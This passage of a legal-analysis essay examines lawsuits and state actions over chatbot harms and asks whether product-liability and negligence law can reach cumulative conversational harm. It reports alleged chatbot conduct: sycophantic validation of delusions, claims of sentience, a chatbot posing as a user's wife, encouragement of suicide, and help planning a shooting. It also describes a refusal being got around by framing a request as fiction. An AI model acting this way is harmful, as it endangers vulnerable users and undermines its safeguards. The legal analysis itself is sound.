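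The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Raines accept that ChatGPT often suggested that Adam reach out for help, but say it then continued the conversation. If there were about 100 referrals and each followed a flagged message, roughly one in four flagged messages would have led to a referral, but neither side's figures show how many did. The Raines also point out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count probably includes every referral to a suicide hotline.

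In one exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted a question and gave crisis resources. It answered after Adam said he was building a character. OpenAI could call this a user getting around a safeguard. The Raines say ChatGPT had taught him how to do this by telling him earlier that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On November 6, 2025, two groups that represent people harmed by technology, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. They then petitioned for one judge to manage all eight cases before trial. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). By then there were twelve cases, which the court calls the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

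Five of the original eight lawsuits concern the deaths of Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (the petition gives his age as both 26 and 32) and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin allege delusions and suicidal thoughts, and Allan Brooks, whose supposed mathematical breakthrough is discussed above, alleges only delusions.

All eight plaintiffs blame the same features of GPT-4o: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. These allegations concern the overall pattern and don't depend on any particular reply. But in four of the death cases, the families also claim that ChatGPT broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. To prove that, they will presumably rely on specific replies to the person who died.

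The petition also says the harm in all eight cases occurred in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering to users. The update may matter in some of the cases, but it can't explain Adam Raine's death, because he died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing it.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. Coordination spares witnesses from answering the same questions in each case, but it can delay a case that was further along. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases, including any dispute over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a new judge took over.

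The group has since grown to about two dozen suits as of July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs and a committee of six to support them, and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

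### Lyons, Gavalas and harm to other people

First County Bank is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft on behalf of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs claim that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

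About three weeks later, Emily Lyons and Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. They allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the judge to pause or dismiss the case, arguing that it was too similar to the one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, so both cases are proceeding. He doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

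Two sets of plaintiffs are therefore suing over the same conversations, one on behalf of Soelberg, who had them with the chatbot, and the other on behalf of his mother, Adams, who took no part in them as far as the claims go. Whatever share of the responsibility Soelberg bears, OpenAI can't say that Adams should have closed the app. His messages also differed from Marta's because they concerned somebody he might hurt. A reply agreeing that his mother was acting strangely might pass a turn-level check, since some suspicions about relatives are correct, but the tenth such reply to the same man is much more worrying.

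In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan (*Gavalas v. Google*). He alleges that Jonathan began using Google's Gemini for everyday tasks, and that it came to present itself as his sentient wife and sent him on dangerous missions in the real world. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, much as OpenAI said about Adam Raine. The alleged missions would be serious failures on their own, but the alleged shift from helping with everyday tasks to acting as his wife concerns the pattern of replies over time.

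Other people have sued over violence or threats by ChatGPT users. Michigan Public (2026) reports seven federal suits by families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. A woman is also suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

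In a third dispute, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for the time being, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). These cases are mainly about what a company should do once it has spotted a dangerous user, whereas Marta's chatbot never flagged anything.

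### The private suits of October 2026

Tech Justice Law, as the group now calls itself, and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and expect them to join the coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of them, including one about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. The lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father, Charbel, describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months." He told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, came up 32 times in three sessions.

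A teenager who asks about Aristotle should get an answer, and no sensible rule would ban the word "flourishing". If the complaint rests mostly on exchanges like these, Habib's case is one of the closest to the problem of acceptable replies adding up to harm. But the suits also allege deliberate encouragement of suicide, so the full transcripts may contain worse replies. The conversations were occasional and took place over three months, which is much lighter use than Adam Raine's. OpenAI could argue that so little contact is unlikely to have changed a boy's view of life, while the family could argue that it shows how quickly the harm can happen.

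The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived. Their lawyers allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis, from which both are recovering. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Neither wish is dangerous in itself. A chatbot might comfort someone by playing her dead relative once, but if it does so every night for months, it could persuade her that the relative is there.

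An earlier suit in San Francisco is broadly similar but involves a more vulnerable user. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and then encouraged him to attempt suicide. The claim about his delusions concerns a pattern of replies, while a single reply could be enough to support the claim about suicide.

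### What the states allege

State governments, by contrast, are suing mainly over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers when it was none of these. The state is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. It wants a court to stop the practices and to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly chose which features to release.

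On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and their suits share long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims at the same time. The main charge is again that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The second is that it collected children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action that a mother and her two children filed in federal court on October 13 also concerns this data collection.

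Most of the states' examples are things a single reply could do, such as giving dangerous medical advice or helping someone plan violence. But the states also describe sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of building dependency. Florida's lawyers say the memory feature let ChatGPT reinforce whatever users told it and draw them further in.

A state can prove its deception claims without showing which reply went wrong. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing that long conversations could harm some of them, the statement could be misleading even if every reply was acceptable. Deception claims therefore suit harm spread thinly across millions of users. OpenAI could answer that a phrase like "core to our mission" expresses an aim and doesn't promise a particular result. If the states win, they might change how the company advertises or designs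 the product without getting Marta any money.

### Which cases come closest to the problem?

The cases of Brooks, Hill, Works and, by his father's account, Habib come closest to cumulative conversational harm, because the main complaint in each is that weeks or months of conversation changed what a person believed. Even these cases may include replies that were plainly wrong when sent, such as the claims of sentience common in the chat logs described earlier.

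The suicide cases involve a mix of acceptable and harmful replies. In *Raine*, a jury could find OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam in his last weeks without considering their conversations from the autumn before. That verdict would be reasonable if the allegations are true, but it would give very little guidance on whether a company is liable when its chatbot was only ever kind. The shooting cases are even less relevant to that question.

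The complaints probably make the cases look less like Marta's than they were. Adam had thousands of chats with ChatGPT, and his parents' lawyers quote a few dozen of the worst replies. One shocking sentence is easier to explain to a jury than six months of agreeable ones. Lawyers may also turn away people whose transcripts contain nothing shocking, so the clearest examples of the problem may never reach a court.

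OpenAI's answer in *Raine* could help someone like Marta. The company argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and that a "full reading of his chat history" shows this. It is asking the court to judge the conversations as a whole rather than by their worst replies. That request is fair, but a company that makes it will find it awkward to insist, when someone like Marta sues, that the court should judge her chatbot one reply at a time.

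## Can a pattern of replies be a product defect?

A court can judge a chatbot's conversations as a whole if the claim is about the product's design. A design defect is a flaw in every unit made to that design, so in a chatbot it would lie in whatever shapes all the replies, such as the training, the memory or the lack of a session limit. In a Florida car-crash case, a person hit by a Lyft driver made a similar claim, arguing that the company's app was defective because it got drivers into the habit of checking it constantly, even while driving. That habit could be dangerous even if no single alert was wrongful. In 2022 the court held that the app was a product.

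Marta could similarly argue that a chatbot is unsafe for lonely people if it remembers their grievances, tends to agree with them and never ends a conversation, and that the company could have built a safer one. She wouldn't have to show that the answer about boundaries was bad advice or, under strict liability, that the company was careless. Of all the legal claims, this one brings a court closest to judging the policy behind the replies. Plaintiffs also prefer it because companies have stronger free-speech and immunity defenses when a claim is about content.

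### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Strict product liability applies to products, not services. US courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Something intangible, such as electricity, can also count if it is distributed and used in much the same way.

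Product liability is difficult to apply to words. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard a case about people who became severely ill after relying on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms. The court held that the printed book might be a product but the information in it was not. Yet a California court had earlier allowed a strict-liability claim over a flight chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. A chatbot resembles the book because it affects people through words, but many people also use it as a tool and rely on its answers, as pilots do with a chart.

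In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that it provided a service. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that its app was a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the ruling depended on the design defects Garcia had alleged. Conway's examples were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content.

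Design and content are hard to separate in this way. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged defects, but a plaintiff could say that about almost anything a chatbot writes. Human mannerisms also consist largely of words. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers announced that the language model itself was a product, although Conway had referred to the app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, interprets the ruling as covering "reinforcement loops". That would include the mutual agreement found in the chat logs, but none of Conway's four examples is such a loop. The case settled, so no appeals court will decide how far the ruling goes.

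Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the product label for social media in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), where young users said that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted them. She explained that courts developed strict liability for mass-produced goods whose buyers never met the maker. A service provider deals with customers directly and adapts to each of them, as the platforms' algorithms do. The faulty chart omitted the same hill for every pilot who bought it, whereas each social media user sees a different feed. Kuhl thought it more accurate to say that the companies had engaged in a course of conduct toward each user. She wrote that applying product law to that conduct would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She dismissed the product claims but let the negligence claim continue.

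Marta might not object to losing the product label on those grounds, because a course of conduct that adapts to the user over time describes what happened to her well. Plaintiffs can also win without that label. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which nonetheless argues that the state should treat such features as products.

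A month after Kuhl's ruling, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, took a third approach in her *In re* order on hundreds of similar suits. She criticized both sides for arguing that the platforms either were or were not products. She instead considered whether each feature the plaintiffs blamed was more like a tangible object or an idea. She compared parental controls to the childproof locks on medicine bottles, and limits on session length to timers and alarms. Claims about these features had nothing to do with what users saw on the platform, so she allowed them to proceed as product claims.

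Her method is easy to apply to the five features of GPT-4o that plaintiffs blame in the coordinated cases against OpenAI, though no court has to follow it for chatbots.

| Feature | Closest ordinary object | Does the complaint depend on what the chatbot wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | A timer or alarm | No |
| Memory of intimate details | A notebook | Partly, if the objection is to what it keeps |
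| Prolonging conversations | An alert that calls the user back | Partly, since the hooks are often questions in the replies |
| Human-like mannerisms | A talking doll | Mostly, though Conway counted them as design |
| Sycophancy | None that is obvious | Yes, on the face of it |

The features that matter most to cumulative harm are near the bottom. Marta lost sleep because nothing ended the conversation, and a timer might have helped. Seven weeks of late-night chess against a computer could have kept her up as much, but the chatbot also assured her that it was healthy to see less of people. Her best argument is that sycophancy comes from training that rewards agreement on any subject, so she can object to the training without objecting to any particular idea. A court might accept this, but doing so would be a bigger step than comparing a session limit to an alarm clock.

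The question is still open for ChatGPT. The coordinated proceeding is officially about product liability, but OpenAI's filings in it call ChatGPT a "software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but his authority is a 1984 California tax dispute about programs on punch cards, which is weak support for a ruling on chatbots. Both suits over the killing of Suzanne Adams claim strict liability (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), so a state judge and a federal judge could reach different answers about the same conversations.

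Plaintiffs call a chatbot a product or a service depending on which helps their case. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law without a license when it helped someone conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer.

### Two ways to prove a defect

Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff has to show that its design is defective. California juries may use either of two tests. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it, or misusing it, in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-benefit* test, the jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks. It considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. Once the plaintiff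 has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This test suits their most serious allegations, since nobody expects a homework helper to explain methods of suicide. It suits Marta's case poorly, because people expect a chatbot to be kind and available at any hour, as hers was. She would have to argue that ordinary users don't expect this to draw them away from their families. That is probably true today. As the risk becomes better known, it will become less true, and the test will protect people like her less. But if a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, as Florida accuses OpenAI of doing, it raises the level of safety they can reasonably expect.

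Kuhl thought that neither test worked for interactive software, because both depend on a product having a settled purpose. Everyone expects a lawn mower to cut grass without injuring them. But a grandmother may want a social network only for pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants it to find customers, so a jury can't say what the ordinary consumer expects or which benefits to count. Chatbots have even more uses. Still, people who want very different things from a product can agree about the worst outcomes, and neither the grandmother nor the business owner would expect it to make them delusional.

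### Weighing a safer design

In practice, Marta would need to describe a better chatbot to win under the risk-benefit test. The families who sued the social media companies listed 22 changes, including limits on the length and frequency of sessions, blocks at certain times of day, and better parental controls. For a chatbot, the obvious candidates are prompts to take a break, ending the conversation when a check of the whole session finds a dangerous pattern, and a memory that doesn't carry talk of a crisis into later sessions.

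Break prompts are the easiest to justify because they cost little and barely interfere with ordinary use. They are also clearly feasible. TikTok introduced a tool in 2022 that helps users limit their time, and the app reminds minors about the tool after they have used the app for 100 minutes in a day. But the tool was off by default when the families sued. A reminder that people can dismiss with a tap also probably does little for someone who can't sleep and is writing to a chatbot at three in the morning.

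A session-level stop would do more good and more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million users are heading for serious harm, and that a check catches 600 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The company would stop about 10,600 people, 94% of whom were not heading for serious harm. Many would be annoyed to lose an evening's work on a novel or a spreadsheet. A few would be in distress, with nobody else to talk to at that hour. If the stop prevented 200 cases of serious harm but caused 50 by cutting people off, it would prevent 150 overall.

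Suppose the same check instead makes the chatbot keep talking but change course, by asking about the user's family, disagreeing more readily and suggesting people who could help. If this causes no new cases, it does better than the stop as long as it prevents more than 150 cases, which is three-quarters of the number the stop prevents directly. It also doesn't interrupt people who are writing novels. A jury that heard only about the stop might clear a company that could have done better with a gentler design. OpenAI allegedly told ChatGPT never to quit a conversation about self-harm. It had a sensible reason to do so, but that reason doesn't justify continuing the conversation in the same way.

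The third design involves memory. Garcia (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, criticized companies for building "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". If a chatbot forgot every crisis, a new session would not resume where the last dark one ended. But if someone described a suicide attempt one night, the chatbot would respond the next day as though nothing had happened, and a session-level check could no longer track warning signs from one day to the next. It would be better to keep warning signs for the safety checks and leave intimate details out of ordinary replies. OpenAI's safety summaries already do part of this. None of these changes would help Marta, because she never mentioned a crisis.

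These designs show a general difficulty for plaintiffs. A company would find it hard to defend leaving out break prompts, but Marta might well have ignored them. Stopping her in her third week might have changed a great deal, but she was only lonely then, and a check sensitive enough to stop her would have stopped an enormous number of other people. To settle such questions, a court would need figures on false alarms and on what users do after an interruption, which usually only the company can collect.

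Changes to the model itself are harder to specify than a timer. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses the words it does. The article suggests that such systems might therefore not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. But a plaintiff doesn't need to explain why one model flatters people to show that another flatters them less. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, the alternative design was the previous version of GPT-4o. A jury could also use tests like *EUDAIMONIA* to compare models that were on sale at the same time, though it would still have to consider whether the less flattering model was worse at other things.

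### Would a warning have been enough?

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. Even under strict liability, California requires that the danger was known, or that scientists could have known of it, when the company distributed the product. McWaters and Stubblefield report that in *Garcia* the failure-to-warn claim went ahead along with the design claim. Kuhl dismissed the equivalent claims against the social media companies because the families had brought them as product claims, but she left open whether users could sue over missing warnings under ordinary negligence.

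Warnings are cheap, and they don't require a company to read anyone's conversations. OpenAI made its August 2025 admission about its safeguards in long conversations on its website, where many users probably never saw it. A prominent notice in the app would clearly be better, but it might help only modestly. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, moderate sycophancy misled some users even though they had been warned.

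Warnings about cumulative harm are also hard to time. On her first day, Marta would have had no reason to think that a warning about dependence applied to her, and by the seventh week she would have stopped noticing it. A message telling her that she had written after two in the morning on ten nights that month would have been much harder to ignore. But to send it, the company would have had to track her use over time, which would have changed the design as well as the warning.

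### Does strict liability suit a conversation?

Some critics think that complaints about a chatbot's design are really complaints about its speech. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the question in *Garcia* is whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however the plaintiff frames it. That is a fair description of the boy's last exchange and of the reply to Marta that boundaries were healthy, but it is less fair to claims about age checks or session limits, which a company could add without changing the wording of any reply.

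Kuhl's objection was more about the purpose of strict liability. Courts impose it partly because a manufacturer is better placed than a consumer to prevent harm and to insure against it. She accepted that some of these reasons might favor the families, but said that if those reasons were enough, almost every tort would become a product claim. She also saw no need for strict liability here, because the families alleged that the companies had addicted children on purpose, making the harmful interactions "features" rather than "bugs", and negligence law can deal with deliberate choices.

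That last argument may favor strict liability for chatbots. Courts created strict liability for unanticipated defects, since a victim may be unable to prove that any particular person was careless. By OpenAI's account, nobody had intended the sycophancy of April 2025 and no test had measured it, though some plaintiffs allege that companies made chatbots addictive on purpose.

The label also matters less than the dispute suggests. For jurors, weighing a design's risks against its benefits is much like deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and Kuhl herself quoted an earlier decision on the "functional similarity" between the two. The main differences are that in a defect case a company can't excuse the design by showing that it was careful, and that in California the company has to justify the design once the plaintiff has linked it to the injury. Gonzalez Rogers's approach is probably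 the most sensible of the three, because a session limit is like a timer in a way that a remark about boundaries isn't. But it would leave the courts to argue about sycophancy, the feature that matters most here.

### New laws in the United States and Europe

Congress could settle by law whether AI systems are products. On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, it was the first federal bill to explicitly classify AI systems as products, and it would create a federal right to sue over harm they cause. In May 2026 the National Law Review article still treated the issue as one for the courts. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

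The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers AI systems and other software, including software that people use online as a service (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), this includes defects that arise after the sale while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. That provision suits chatbots because their makers can change them quickly after release.

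The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected this date from December 9 in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing app counts as a new product.

People generally can't sue a company under a directive until their own country has written it into national law, which all 27 EU members must do by December 9. By late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Twelve others had drafts, and Reed Smith expected the parliaments of Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the fall. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing a draft. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg,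 Malta, Portugal or Spain.

For cumulative harm, the rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in a form people can understand. Denmark's draft would let a court order a company to compile new documents from existing information. A Danish judge could perhaps make a company chart a user's flagged messages week by week, as the Raines' lawyers did for Adam. Finland's draft would limit such orders to how existing evidence is presented.

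Courts may also presume part of the case in the injured person's favor, and Freeman and colleagues list three situations:

- If an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage, the court may presume that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court may presume that the defect caused it.
- If the case is so technical that the injured person faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

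Seven weeks of kind replies would hardly count as an obvious malfunction, and the second presumption applies only once a defect is established, so Marta would need the third. Finland and Sweden have drafted that presumption in less demanding language, which might help someone like her, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive lets countries lower the threshold.

Most of the countries with published laws or drafts also keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale, though Finland does not. A company would find this defense hard to use for a chatbot released now, after more than a year of research and public warnings about long conversations.

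Marta's biggest obstacle in Europe would probably be the type of harm she suffered. The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Psychosis or severe depression would qualify. Sleeping five hours a night and no longer phoning her sister probably would not, unless a doctor diagnosed a disorder. The Dutch draft doesn't expressly mention medical recognition, so courts there might take a broader view.

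## Can a company be negligent when no single reply was?

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product, so Marta could have a case even in a court that calls it a service. She would first have to prove duty and breach, and the company's obvious answer on breach is that nobody can point to a careless reply.

### Does the company owe its users a duty?

In California, the default answer is yes. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only when public policy clearly supports them. In her Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling on social media, Judge Kuhl held that the companies therefore had a duty not to harm users through how they designed and ran their platforms. The companies objected that they had no "special relationship" with users, like the one that obliges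 a hospital to protect a patient. Kuhl thought the families suing them didn't need one, because they were complaining about what the companies themselves had done.

When California courts consider an exception, they weigh factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), including how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the conduct was, and what burden a duty would put on the defendant and the community. Foreseeability matters most, but at this stage courts ask only whether this general kind of carelessness is likely enough to cause this general kind of harm. A chatbot company couldn't escape a duty by showing that it couldn't have predicted what would happen to Marta in particular. Kuhl also counted an inability to sleep among the families' physical injuries, which may help Marta because courts are warier of claims for distress alone.

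Courts do not always impose a duty of care when harm is foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court agreed that an employer could foresee workers carrying COVID-19 home to their families, but it refused to impose a duty toward those families because the burden on businesses and the courts would have been too great. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker because Marta is the company's own customer and the company controls every reply she gets.

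A duty not to harm people is also narrower than a duty to help them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued the pastors who had counseled their son before he died by suicide. The same court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because it worried that such a duty could deter people from seeking help.

A chatbot company might compare itself to those pastors. The comparison would help it answer the complaint that the chatbot failed to help Marta by never asking about her sister. It would help much less against the complaint that the chatbot told her it was healthy to see less of people, because that was something the chatbot did. Marta's best argument would be that both complaints are about how the chatbot handled the conversation. A driver who doesn't brake has also failed to do something, but we call it careless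 driving because he was driving the car.

### When does it have to protect other people?

The best-known duty to protect an outsider comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They soon let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family. About two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that if therapists know that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should know it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

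In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company has also argued that British Columbia courts should hear the cases. If British Columbia's law governs the claims, *Tarasoff* would not be binding in them.

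OpenAI has a good point about scale. A therapist assesses one patient at a time and can follow professional standards, whereas ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Suppose 800 of them are planning violence, and a detector catches 80% of those 800 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 640 people who are planning violence and about 80,000 who aren't. If the company had to report them all, over 99% of its reports to the police would be about people who weren't planning violence.

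That point is weaker once staff have looked at a particular account. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account eight months before the attack, and staff had debated whether to tell the police. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. By then the company was deciding about one person, much as a therapist does. OpenAI might still argue that her case differs from Poddar's because she had described scenes of gun violence without threatening anyone identifiable.

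Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, argues that ChatGPT should have realized what "the combination of Ikner's inputs" would lead to, referring to the suspected gunman, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asks when a building is busy may only want to avoid a line, and someone who asks about ammunition may hunt. Both questions from one person, along with others about past shootings, would be more concerning. But state authorities say ChatGPT gave advice on the time and place that would maximize victims, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. If Ikner asked for it in those terms, that reply alone was enough for negligence.

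OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It argues in that case that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That argument is strongest against the charge that it failed to step in. Joshi also claims that the product itself was defective and helped the gunman plan, and a company can owe a duty for its own part in creating a danger even if somebody else directly causes the harm. Kuhl relied on a 2023 decision about a pedestrian who tripped over a rental scooter that a customer had left in a bad place. The scooter company owed her a duty because the way it managed its scooters had added to the risk. That duty didn't require a special relationship with her or the customer.

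### Taking on a duty, and handing over something dangerous

A company can also take on a new duty. Under the rule on *negligent undertaking*, people who set out to protect others have to do it with reasonable care, at least if doing it badly increases the danger or if others rely on them. For example, a volunteer lifeguard can't leave without telling the swimmers, even though they had no duty to volunteer.

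Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in July 2026, makes this claim against Sam Altman personally. Lines, a 34-year-old with bipolar disorder, began in 2023 by asking ChatGPT for a poem about a pizzeria. In the spring of 2025, he alleges, it confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged a suicide attempt, which he survived. His lawyers claim that Altman took over the safety work on GPT-4o before its release and cut it from months to days. That passage of the complaint contains little about Lines, and it refers to "Sam's death", so the lawyers probably reused it from another case. Kuhl dismissed a negligent-undertaking claim against the social media companies.

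The rule might fit monitoring better. If a company tells parents that it watches for signs of crisis, and they become less watchful as a result, the company should watch carefully. But it would owe care only in that task. As of May 2026, OpenAI's safety summaries didn't cover gradual dependence, so Marta had nothing to rely on.

*Negligent entrustment* is giving something to someone you know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The doctrine suits cumulative harm in one respect, because the careless act is giving someone access to the chatbot or letting them keep it, so no single reply has to be wrong.

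In April 2026 a woman made this the first claim in her suit over a former boyfriend, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). She alleges that he came to believe he had cured sleep apnea, and that ChatGPT told him powerful people were watching him. It also allegedly wrote dozens of mock-clinical reports on their relationship, one of which gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family and colleagues. The main events, by her account, were these:

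1. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day.
2. On August 29 it restored the account, apologized and said it had made a mistake.
3. Over the next few days he emailed OpenAI a link to a report that named Doe. He also wrote that he was producing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them.
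4. On November 13 Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her with ChatGPT's help. A reply the next day called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more.
5. He began to threaten her, and in January 2026 police arrested him. He faces four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats.

If this is accurate, Doe's warning is the strongest part of the case, since OpenAI no longer had to predict who the victim might be. The August decision is harder to judge. Doe says a reviewer restored an account that contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but she knows of that title from a screenshot he sent about four weeks later, so the reviewer may never have seen it. Doe had no access to the chats when she sued, and a judge then ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI says it first heard of the situation on April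 8 and suspended the account that day. That is hard to reconcile with its alleged reply in November, unless OpenAI was referring to his release from custody.

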